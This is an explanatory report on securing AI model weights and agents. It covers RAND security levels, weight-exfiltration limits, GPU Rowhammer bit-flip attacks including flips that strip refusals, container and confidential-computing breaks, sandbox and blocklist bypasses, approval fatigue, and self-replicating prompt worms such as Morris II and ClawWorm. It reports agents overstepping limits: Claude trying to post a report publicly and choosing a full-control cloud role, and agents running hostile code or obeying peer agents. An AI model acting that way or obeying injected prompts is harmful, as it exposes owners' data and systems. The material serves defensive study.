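|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies when the weights are a top priority |

The risk from a software vulnerability depends on who is attacking. RAND estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, but they show why a company that calls its weights "secure" needs to say which attackers they are secure against.

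RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and reducing the number of people with access. That was not yet standard practice. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says some weights are still on researchers' laptops.

The framework is still in use. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts it to research secrets, which are harder to guard because someone can pass them on in a short conversation. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, begins turning the framework's top level into requirements for data centres.

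### What the laboratories claim

Anthropic protects its most capable models under its own standard, called ASL-3. In May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. These include requiring two people to approve any access to the weights, which makes theft harder for a lone insider, and allowing staff computers to run only approved programs.

ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but cover different attackers. SL3 covers insiders, but Anthropic's August 2026 risk report excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3's scope, along with state attackers with new, undisclosed exploits. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, could stop such attackers.

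On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify the story, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that neither is fully at SL3. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes her as saying this is "well below" what would stop a state like China.

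According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI replied that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. OpenAI did not specify a level in that reply. In July 2025, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI kept internal systems off the internet by default and let employees see only the projects they had clearance for. The Israeli news site ynet reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of staff to security work. The Financial Times story contained no evidence that anyone had stolen either company's models.

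Other laboratories have more often made promises about security than measurable claims. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, found that every policy it examined commits the developer to protecting weights against more sophisticated thieves as its models become more dangerous.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls for its weights, but the public version hides caveats on six of them without identifying which. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but hadn't.

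Much of the hardware also belongs to other companies. An online critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that teams at Amazon and Google could extract Claude's weights from their own data centres without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business. This is an inference from the access those companies have, and nobody has tested it. But Anthropic itself says that protecting the weights is getting harder, partly because the number of providers is growing and their security is uneven.

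Both companies could probably stop most criminals but not a determined state. This estimate rests partly on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's own account supports it, and the company had no obvious reason to understate its security.

### Slowing a thief down

The weights of a large model are an awkward thing to steal because there is so much data. Anthropic takes advantage of this by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The time a thief needs is:

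time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

Copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second, so a thief could finish overnight. At 10 megabits a second it takes about 9.3 days, which gives the owner much longer to notice.

The limit needn't interfere with ordinary use, because text takes little bandwidth. Ten megabits a second can carry more than a million characters of answers every second. Images and video need more bandwidth. Staff also sometimes have to copy the weights to a new data centre, and an attacker would look for whatever exception the owner makes for those copies.

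Compression weakens defences that rely on the weights file being large. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, and rounding each one to four bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size. The rounded model usually performs somewhat worse but may still be worth stealing.

| Size of the copy | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
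| 250 gigabytes, after rounding | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 23 days |

A thief can also weaken this defense by sending data slowly. Traffic at a tenth of the permitted speed may look normal and still deliver the smaller copy in just over three weeks. If each machine has its own limit, splitting the file among ten machines restores the original speed. It's therefore better to limit the total data leaving the site, and to set off an alarm when the volume over a month approaches the size of a compressed copy.

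Limits on outgoing traffic don't stop someone from carrying out a disk, or a competitor from training a new model on the old one's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's August report sets the threshold for a successful distillation attack at roughly 10,000 transcripts that make the new model measurably better, and that much text is far smaller than the weights. The limits also don't prevent tampering, because the attacker's changes arrive as incoming traffic.

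### How a program can flip bits in a GPU's memory

Models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and a running model's weights sit in the GPU's memory. An attacker may be able to use a fault called Rowhammer to change the weights without permission to write to them.

The memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip recharges every row many times a second. Opening one row over and over makes the neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before it is recharged, a 1 can become a 0, or the reverse. The attacker only has to run a program on the same GPU and read their own data very quickly. Memory chips are designed to try to prevent this by detecting busy rows and recharging their neighbours early, but attackers also open decoy rows so that the detection misses some of the busy ones.

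Flipping a single bit in a weight can greatly change its value because of how computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. The format adds 15 to the exponent before storing it, so for 0.5, which is 2⁻¹, the exponent bits hold 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits gives 11110, or 30, and the number becomes 2¹⁵, which is 32,768.

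A model multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results. A weight that is 65,536 times too large can swamp the others in its sum, and the error then spreads to later layers. Flipping the last fraction bit instead would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, which would probably make no noticeable difference.

### GPUHammer and the attacks that followed

*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration of Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. The attack reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models by up to 80% with error correction switched off.

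Three more attacks, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, soon went further by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory each program can use. This let an ordinary program take control of the whole computer. Two of the three worked only if the owner had turned off the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the main memory a device can reach.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains why these attacks flipped so few bits. The GPU was merging many of the repeated reads into one, and the attackers were spending as much time on decoy rows as on the rows meant to cause flips. The researchers spread the reads across different groups of threads and read the rows meant to cause flips more often, which flipped thousands of times as many bits as GPUHammer had. The figures below are for cards with error correction off, and those for the earlier attacks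 come from the original papers.

| Attack | GPU | Flipped bits per gigabyte | What the attack achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | Less accurate models |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | Control of the host, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 | Crashes and control of the host, even with error correction on |
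| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 | More flips, but the researchers couldn't test this card with error correction on |

NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer is to turn on error-correcting memory, or ECC. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair one wrong bit in each group of 16 bytes and detect two. The extra bits take up 6.25% of the memory, or three of the A6000's 48 gigabytes, and ECC can slow programs by up to 10%.

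ECC would have stopped the first four attacks, but GPUThor sometimes flips two or three bits in the same group. On an A6000 with ECC enabled, two-bit errors occurred about once an hour, and each one shut down the GPU. Recovery on a cloud machine can take around 20 minutes, so a persistent attacker could keep a GPU offline more than a fifth of the time.

A three-bit error is more dangerous than a two-bit error because the GPU can treat it as a one-bit error, change the wrong bit and keep running. Lin and colleagues found one such error with ECC on, and it was enough to take control of the host even with the IOMMU on. Two-bit errors were also enough when the IOMMU was off, because programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds after the GPU detects the problem. Finding usable errors took about four days, and the attack then took under two minutes.

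ECC is still worth using, because without it a single bit flip can be enough for an attack to succeed, and attackers can produce tens of thousands. Owners should also keep the IOMMU on and watch the count of corrected errors, which rises during an attack. The count isn't fully reliable, because it largely stops increasing after a few thousand errors.

These attacks work only under narrow conditions. The attacker must run code on the victim's GPU, either as another customer or through a compromised program. GPUThor worked on four workstation cards of one generation, but not on the newer GDDR6 cards that Lin and colleagues tried, nor on cards with HBM, the memory in most large AI data centres. GPUThor is therefore a more immediate concern for a company running an open model on rented workstation cards than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

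### Wrecking a model or steering it

GPUHammer sabotaged models by making them worse, but it didn't take control of them. An agent with a wrecked model produces nonsense, and its owner will probably notice. To steer the agent, an attacker has to change particular weights so that the model does what the attacker wants but otherwise works normally.

An attacker may not need to change much of a model's weights to alter its behavior. Lin and colleagues cite *PrisonBreak*, a 2025 paper by Coalson and others, which removed language models' trained refusals by flipping at most 25 chosen bits. Working out which bits to flip requires a copy of the weights. Anyone can download an open model and do this in advance, but for a closed model, the attacker would presumably have to steal the weights first.

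The chosen bits also have to be in memory cells that can flip. At GPUThor's rate on the A6000, only about one bit in 75,000 can flip, so 25 particular bits would almost never all be in such cells by chance. The attacker would have to repeatedly get the GPU to place the right parts of the model on those cells.

The attacks on page tables offer an easier way. One well-placed bit flip there can let the attacker read and write any part of the GPU's memory. The attacker can then edit or copy the weights directly, without more hammering. The distinction between wrecking a model and steering it is therefore less reassuring than it was in 2025.

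Changes to the weights in memory disappear when the server reloads them from disk, unless the attacker has also altered the file. Checking the file's hash won't reveal a change made only in memory. The owner can instead periodically compare the loaded weights with the original, or restart the server on a schedule.

### Containers on a shared machine

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one machine, each in its own container. A container separates a program from the others but shares the host's operating system. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects these containers to the GPUs. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

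The toolkit runs small setup programs on the host as each container starts. These are also called hooks, but they have nothing to do with the hooks in an agent's settings. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw to a mistake in how the toolkit handled them:

1. An attacker rents GPU time and uploads a container that includes a malicious library.
2. As the container starts, the toolkit runs a hook with high permissions on the host.
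3. The hook loads the attacker's library, which now has the same permissions.
4. The attacker controls the host and can reach the other customers' containers.

According to SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw*, the attacker needed only the library and three lines of setup instructions to reach other customers' data and private models. The Hacker News quotes a warning from NVIDIA that also lists data tampering. The flaw therefore allowed theft and tampering without the attacker touching the victim's software or account.

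As of 18 July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw, according to MITRE's official record. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) lists fixes in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which manages the toolkit on larger systems. Customers who rent a machine usually can't install either fix themselves and have to ask whether the provider has.

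Customers with valuable weights can also pay for a machine of their own, or at least a separate virtual machine, which has its own operating system. An attacker who escapes from a container must then cross another barrier. A dedicated machine also keeps other customers from hammering its memory.

### Confidential computing

The methods so far assume that the owner trusts whoever runs the machine. Confidential computing aims to protect the weights even from the cloud provider's administrators, or from an intruder with the same powers. It works roughly like this:

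1. The processor runs the owner's software in a protected virtual machine and encrypts everything that machine writes to memory. The encryption key stays inside the processor.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip should hold. This signed report is called an attestation.
3. The owner checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.
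4. If both are right, the owner sends the key that unlocks the weights.

Intel and AMD build confidential computing into server processors, under the names TDX and SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA offers a version for GPUs. It would limit the damage from a container escape, provided each customer has a separate protected virtual machine. Like a signature on a model file, an attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it's free of flaws. An attacker who breaks into an inference server through a bug is already inside the protected area.

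Physical access is the bigger weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix presented *TEE.fail*. They placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the current standard, and recorded the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News reports that the equipment cost under $1,000.

The attack works because the encryption is deterministic: the same data written to the same place always looks the same once encrypted. The researchers could work out a secret key by watching for repeated patterns while the processor used it. They recovered attestation keys this way, including some from fully updated machines.

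Someone with such a key can sign a false report for an unprotected machine. An owner who checks the report will believe the machine is protected, and may send it the key that unlocks the weights. The researchers also used stolen keys to get past NVIDIA's GPU protection, so AI programs ran without it while the checks still passed.

TEE.fail came weeks after two similar attacks on older DDR4 memory, Battering RAM and WireTap. Attackers don't always need special equipment. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by studying patterns in encrypted memory.

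Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem, SC Media reports, because both consider physical attacks outside these products' scope. That is a fair description, and an attack that requires opening a server can't be carried out remotely. But customers often buy confidential computing because they don't trust the people who run the data centre. Those people can open the servers, and a state that wanted the weights badly enough could recruit one of them.

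Confidential computing therefore protects well against remote intruders but poorly against anyone who can handle the hardware. An owner can reduce the remaining risk by accepting attestations only from chips on a list of known machines, kept in buildings where staff can't work on a server alone. A key extracted from an unlisted machine would then be useless, but a key from a listed machine would still work.

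## Confining a captured agent and stopping the spread to others

None of the defences so far is certain to keep an attacker out, so defenders also have to plan for a captured agent. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a company's website, and an attacker captures the agent with a malicious issue comment. If the agent runs with the developer's files, accounts and network access, the attacker can do almost anything the developer can. The agent's owner can remove much of this access in advance, but software outside the model has to enforce the limits, because the attacker decides what the model tries to do.

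### Files, network access and credentials

The sandbox should let the agent read and write the folder containing the website's code, which it needs to fix the bug, but not the developer's other projects, browser passwords or SSH keys. The agent's own settings and instruction files should be read-only. These rules have to cover every tool that can write a file. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of self-spreading attacks on OpenClaw, found that restricting shell commands didn't stop agents from changing their instruction files, because OpenClaw writes files through a separate tool.

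The agent also needs to reach the company's code repository and perhaps a package registry. A proxy, a program that all the agent's traffic passes through, can block every other destination. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) recommends running the proxy outside the sandbox so that a captured agent can't change the proxy's rules.

An agent can still leak data through an approved site if the site accepts uploads. Rehberger sent orders to ChatGPT through GitHub, and AISI's agents left each other messages there. A proxy that checks only the domain name will allow writes to the attacker's repository as well as the company's, so it's better to let the agent read from GitHub generally but write only to the company's repository. Restricting writes also helps when there is no attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes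 a case where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check blocked the attempt.

The agent could have a token that expires after an hour and only lets it propose changes to this one repository. A thief would have an hour to propose bad changes, and someone else would still have to approve them. The agent shouldn't choose its own permissions. In another of Anthropic's cases, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it picked a role with full control of the cloud account.

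Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is safer still. The harness or proxy can add the key to a request after the request leaves the sandbox. A captured agent can still misuse the key through that channel, but the attacker can't copy it and use it elsewhere. Pasquini and colleagues examined 12 open-source agents that look for security weaknesses in other systems, and could steal secrets from 11 of them. The part of each agent that ran commands didn't need any of those secrets.

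The agent should also have its own account instead of using the developer's. The logs then show which actions were the agent's, and the owner can suspend it without locking the developer out. If several agents share one identity, an attacker who captures one of them gets the access of them all. One of the 12 tools, RedAmon, gave its sandbox the same internal key as its central services. With that key, an attacker in the sandbox could read the records of every user's past sessions, including any passwords users had typed into the chat.

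### What containers, virtual machines and operating-system sandboxes share with the host

All of these limits work only if the agent cannot escape its sandbox. The main types of sandbox differ in how much they share with the host, especially whether they share its kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices.

| Type | What it shares with the host | What an attacker needs to get out |
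|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, and any files and programs that the rules allow | A flaw in the kernel or a gap in the rules |
| Container | The kernel, and any folders or networks that the owner shares | A flaw in the kernel or an excessive permission |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), and anything the owner shares | A flaw in the hypervisor or in something shared |

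An operating-system sandbox runs a program directly on the host under a set of rules. It starts quickly and suits a developer's laptop, but the owner has to get the rules right. A container has its own set of files, so a program inside it can't reach the host's files unless the owner shares them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel is still confined to the virtual machine. It uses more memory and usually takes longer to start, but this is generally worthwhile for an agent that regularly reads strangers' text and runs code.

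The exceptions an owner makes to a sandbox's restrictions may matter more than the type of sandbox. Of the 12 tools that Pasquini and colleagues tested, three had no sandbox and nine could run commands in a container. The researchers still reached the host from seven of those nine. Scanning a network requires permissions that containers don't normally have, and some developers granted far more than their tools needed. Some containers could send commands to Docker, the program that manages containers, which removes the separation between container and host.

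Another tool, AIRecon, let its container use the host's network. An attacker inside the container could therefore reach the harness's control interface, which required no password, and use it to run code on the host. A virtual machine connected to the same interface would have had the same problem. The study didn't test virtual machines, so it can't show how much safer they are than containers.

Pasquini and colleagues propose running most commands in a container with no special permissions. A second container would have the permissions for network scanning, but would accept only a few fixed requests, so the model couldn't run its own code there. Files would leave the sandbox through a single checked channel instead of a shared folder. They based this design on the flaws they found, but don't report testing it.

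### Why a list of forbidden commands fails

Some harnesses try to control the agent by blocking dangerous commands. MS-Agent, an agent framework from the model-sharing platform ModelScope, compared each shell command with a list of forbidden patterns before running it. CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) explains that attackers could get around the list by encoding a command, disguising it or writing it in a different syntax (CVE-2026-2256).

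The filter checks a command's text against a list, but the shell runs the command as a small program. That program can assemble another command from pieces, decode it or read it from a file, so text that matches nothing on the list can produce a forbidden command when it runs. Like the lists that pickle scanners use, this list can never be complete.

An attacker who got MS-Agent to read a malicious document could run any command with the agent's permissions. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026) lists version 1.6.0rc1 and all earlier versions as affected. CERT notified ModelScope in January 2026 but had received no reply or patch by 2 March. It advises users to run the agent in a sandbox or with minimal permissions, and to replace the list of forbidden commands with a strict list of permitted ones.

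A list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones because anything its author forgot stays blocked. It fails if a permitted program can run other programs. Zhang and colleagues cite a bug report from an OpenClaw user who chose "Always Allow" for a harmless command that displays the user's name. OpenClaw then approved the whole shell, which allowed every command. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written their own rules for allowing shell commands. Many of these rules allowed anything run through Python, and therefore any code.

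Filters can also fail because they check an agent's commands but not its network traffic. RedAmon had a list of about 150 websites that its agent must not touch, including those of governments and banks. It checked only the model's proposed commands against the list, so the list had no effect once an attacker had code running in the sandbox. Seven of the 12 tools had similar restrictions, and Pasquini and colleagues got past all of them. A proxy outside the sandbox would have blocked forbidden traffic whichever program sent it.

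### Why the agent's own caution isn't a boundary

Even a capable model may fail to notice that a program is dangerous, and run it. Pasquini and colleagues tested this by asking agents to check the security of servers that the researchers controlled. Each server offered a hostile program that looked useful for the job. Nothing on the server told the agent to run it, so there was no injected instruction for the model to resist or for a filter to detect.

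The researchers rebuilt ten of the tools in a common framework and ran each with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on three servers. In 176 of the 180 runs (97.8%), the agent downloaded the program and ran it, which gave the researchers control of the agent's sandbox. The agents did this even though they knew they were in an untrusted environment and had examined the program first. In the other four runs, the model refused to do a security test at all.

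These agents had an unusually good reason to run unfamiliar software, since their job is to investigate suspicious systems. An email assistant would probably run it less often. Pasquini and his colleagues also work for Cracken, whose AI tool for security testing competes with some of the products they criticise. But the result is so lopsided that owners of this kind of agent should assume it will eventually run hostile software.

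### How often people approve requests without reading them

A person who approves each action could catch what the model misses, but Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

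The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful on real projects. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check called auto mode. But its data on real users suggest the same fatigue, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenClaw user who weakened the approval system because it took up 20 to 30 minutes a day.

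Auto mode uses a separate classifier to judge each action. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but it still can't reliably confine an agent. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried three times would have about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who may well approve.

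Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic hired, also tested auto mode with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, running each one ten times. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested with auto mode on. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so there was little room for improvement. The difference was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time when it ran in Codex with full access and 5.8% of the time with Codex's own automated reviewer.

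The most practical lesson is to ask people less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it's dangerous, but they seem to read it. In the website example, the agent could edit and test code in its sandbox without asking, and a developer would review the finished change before it went live. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

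Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. An owner who finds this tiresome may switch the sandbox off, so a slightly looser sandbox can be safer than a strict one if people are more likely to leave it on.

### Morris II and self-replicating prompts

A captured agent that can send messages may be able to capture others. The npm worms spread by copying code into packages, but a worm can also be made of text. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) with Morris II, which they call the first worm aimed at applications built on generative AI.

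Morris II relied on a self-replicating prompt, a piece of text that causes a model to include the same text in its output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* divides the prompt into three parts: a jailbreak to make the model obey, an instruction to repeat the whole prompt, and a payload. It spread between email assistants as follows:

1. The attacker sends an email containing the prompt, and the recipient's assistant stores it automatically.
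2. Later, the assistant is drafting another message and retrieves the stored email because it seems relevant.
3. The model obeys the prompt, copying it into the draft along with private details from other emails.
4. The draft goes out, and the next recipient's assistant stores it.

The worm spreads without anyone clicking a link or opening an attachment. A laboratory simulation tested it on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails are public. In one configuration, the worm captured a new assistant with about one in five messages that the assistants generated. Nobody has reported it spreading through real email systems.

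An assistant passed Morris II on only if it looked up the poisoned email again. The worm didn't change the assistant's instructions.

### How ClawWorm spread between agents

ClawWorm, since renamed AgentWorm, overcomes that weakness by writing itself into the agent's instruction file. Zhang and colleagues tested it on unmodified copies of OpenClaw that exchanged messages through a simulated chat. A captured agent prompts another agent to add the worm's text to its own AGENTS.md file. The second agent then runs the payload at the start of each session and passes the worm on whenever it messages other agents.

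The worm could arrive as a link to a web page, a recommended skill or a direct message. The researchers tested each route with three payloads on five models and ran every combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials. The infected agent could make up to three attempts per trial, each lasting up to eight turns. The table shows the share of trials in which each stage succeeded.

| Model | Persistence | Execution | Propagation | All three |
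|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

In 63% of trials, the text reached the instruction file (persistence), the payload ran after a restart (execution), and the agent later sent out the worm in response to an ordinary request (propagation). Skills had the highest success rate, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages.

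The worm was considerably more successful when it could try again. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 54% after one attempt to 78% after all three. A model's refusal rate for a single message therefore overstates how well it will resist repeated attempts by a neighbouring agent.

In 90 further trials, no agent had removed the worm from its instruction file after five restarts. The researchers also let the worm spread along chains of up to five agents. It usually got most of the way through skills and web links, which deliver an exact copy each time. Through direct messages, it averaged only three steps because each model reworded the text slightly, gradually weakening it. In one case, an order from a "coordinator" became a suggestion from a peer.

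Adding warnings to the agents' instructions helped only moderately. On four of the models, the success rate fell from 65% to 37% with the strictest wording, which told the agents never to change their own files at the request of a message, web page or skill. OpenClaw's built-in controls had clearer effects:

| Stage | No added control | Restricted shell commands | Docker sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
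| Persistence | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Execution | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Propagation | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting shell commands stopped the payloads but hardly slowed the worm. The agents seemed healthy but still infected others, so an owner who checked only for harmful commands would conclude that the defence had worked.

The Docker sandbox stopped the spread because it discarded changes to the instruction file when the session ended. It would presumably discard useful changes too, so the owner has to save those some other way. The tests measured propagation after the worm had tried to install itself, so the finding of zero spread doesn't rule out an agent forwarding the message during the session in which it arrives.

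Of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that Zhang and colleagues could read, 62% required a login, but none had the sandbox turned on. A login keeps strangers from controlling an agent directly, but the worm arrives through conversations the agent has already joined. The figures describe OpenClaw in spring 2026, and people who publish their settings may not be typical.

An adapted version of the OpenClaw attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a separate framework, even though Hermes scanned new skills for malicious code. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also studies worms that cross from one agent platform to another.

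A worm can use a language model without relying on other agents to follow its instructions. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a prototype that uses an open-weight model to direct its break-ins. Because the model runs locally, no AI company can block its requests. The worm works more slowly than a traditional one. Filtering messages between agents would do little against it, but ordinary network security can limit its spread.

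### Trust between agents

Agents that work together have to act on each other's requests, which a captured agent can exploit. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would install malware when the request came from different sources. The agents could all run commands, and their system prompts told them to work "efficiently and securely".

| Source of the request | Models that ran the malware |
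|---|---|
| The user's message | 17 of 18 |
| Hidden text in a document | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 |

Meta's Llama 4 refused instructions from the user and the document but followed those from the other agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused only the instructions in the document. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the 100% figure makes it look. A model counted as vulnerable if any one of the malicious prompts worked, so the table doesn't show how often each model obeyed. The difference between users and agents comes from a single model. The system prompt also told the second agent that other agents would call on it to complete operations, which may have made it more obedient. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and in the newer ClawWorm tests, models often refused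 direct messages from other agents, so they don't trust each other unconditionally.

The safest rule is to treat a message from another agent as untrusted input. Checking the sender's identity isn't enough, because a captured agent can send malicious requests from its real account. The receiving agent's permissions should depend on the original user's task, not on which agent is asking. If an agent that summarises support emails asks another to install software, the harness should block the request, because summarising emails doesn't require it. Where possible, agents should exchange fixed fields, such as an order number and a date, which leave little room for a self-replicating prompt.

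### When a worm grows and when it dies out

A text worm grows if each captured agent captures more than one other on average. A simple formula for that number is:

*R* = *n* × *a* × *b* × *c*

Here *n* is the number of agents that receive the worm from one captured agent, *a* is the chance that a recipient's model reads the message, *b* is the chance that it then obeys, and *c* is the chance that it then passes the worm on.

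Suppose a captured agent writes to 20 others, and the three chances are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6. Then *R* = 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the worm keeps spreading. If the owner limits each agent to 10 recipients, *R* falls to 0.6 and the worm dies out.

| | *R* = 1.2 | *R* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Captured at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Newly captured in round 1 | 12 | 6 |
| Newly captured in round 5 | About 25 | Fewer than 1 |
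| Newly captured in round 10 | About 62 | Almost none |

With *R* = 0.6, the worm would capture about 25 agents, including the first ten. That may still be a serious incident, but the outbreak would end without anyone having to find every copy.

Imperfect defences can stop a worm. With 20 recipients, lowering the chance of obeying from 20% to 16% would bring *R* to 0.96, just below the threshold. Halving any of the four numbers halves *R*. A limit on recipients is often the easiest to enforce, because ordinary software can count messages without judging their content. The limit will sometimes block a legitimate mass mailing, which a person can approve separately.

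Containing a more persuasive worm requires much stronger limits. Zhang and colleagues assumed that each agent meets five others per round and multiplied this by the success rates they had measured. By this estimate, each infected agent would infect 4.2 others per round with Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 with Kimi-K2.5. In their simulation of 40,000 agents, about 95% or more were infected in the long run if owners cleaned 5% of the infected agents each round. Cleaning half of them each round still left 37% to 58% infected. But the researchers did not measure how many contacts agents have, and many personal agents may rarely talk to other agents. The researchers expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs, partly because people might notice the strange requests.

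The formula leaves out several things that could change the outcome:

- **Chance.** With *R* = 1.2 and a single captured agent, the worm would still die out by luck about two times in three, if each recipient's response is independent. Starting from ten captured agents, it would almost always take hold.
- **Overlapping contacts.** Colleagues tend to write to the same people, so many messages reach agents that the worm has already captured. Growth slows as this happens.
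- **Unequal contacts.** An average of 10 recipients can hide one agent that writes to a company-wide mailing list. That agent may spread the worm widely even if *R* is below one for a typical agent.
- **Shared models.** If every agent uses the same model, a prompt that works on one will probably work on most of them. Using several models can limit the damage, but each of them then has to be secured and updated.
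- **Repeated attempts.** The formula counts each recipient once, while ClawWorm kept trying after a refusal.
- **Time and cleaning.** *R* doesn't show whether a round takes a minute or a week, which determines whether anyone can intervene. A cleaned agent can also catch the worm again from a neighbour, so owners may have to cut the connections between agents before they start cleaning.

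## Testing whether the defences hold

Published figures for how often attacks get past these defences can differ widely, even for the same model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in a public competition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on the same model succeeded 4.7% of the time, and that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. These figures all come from tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company, and can all be right because the tests had different rules.

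### What a test has to specify

An attack's success rate depends first on what the attacker can see. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can post text where the agent will read it and can observe whether an attack worked, but can't see the model or its defences. Participants in the competition could also read the agent's conversation up to that point, and they knew exactly which action they had to make it take. An attacker who knows how the defence works would have a further advantage.

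The number of tries matters too. Testers can report the share of all tries that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one try succeeded, and the second figure is often much higher. They should also state whether the attackers could revise their attacks after each failure.

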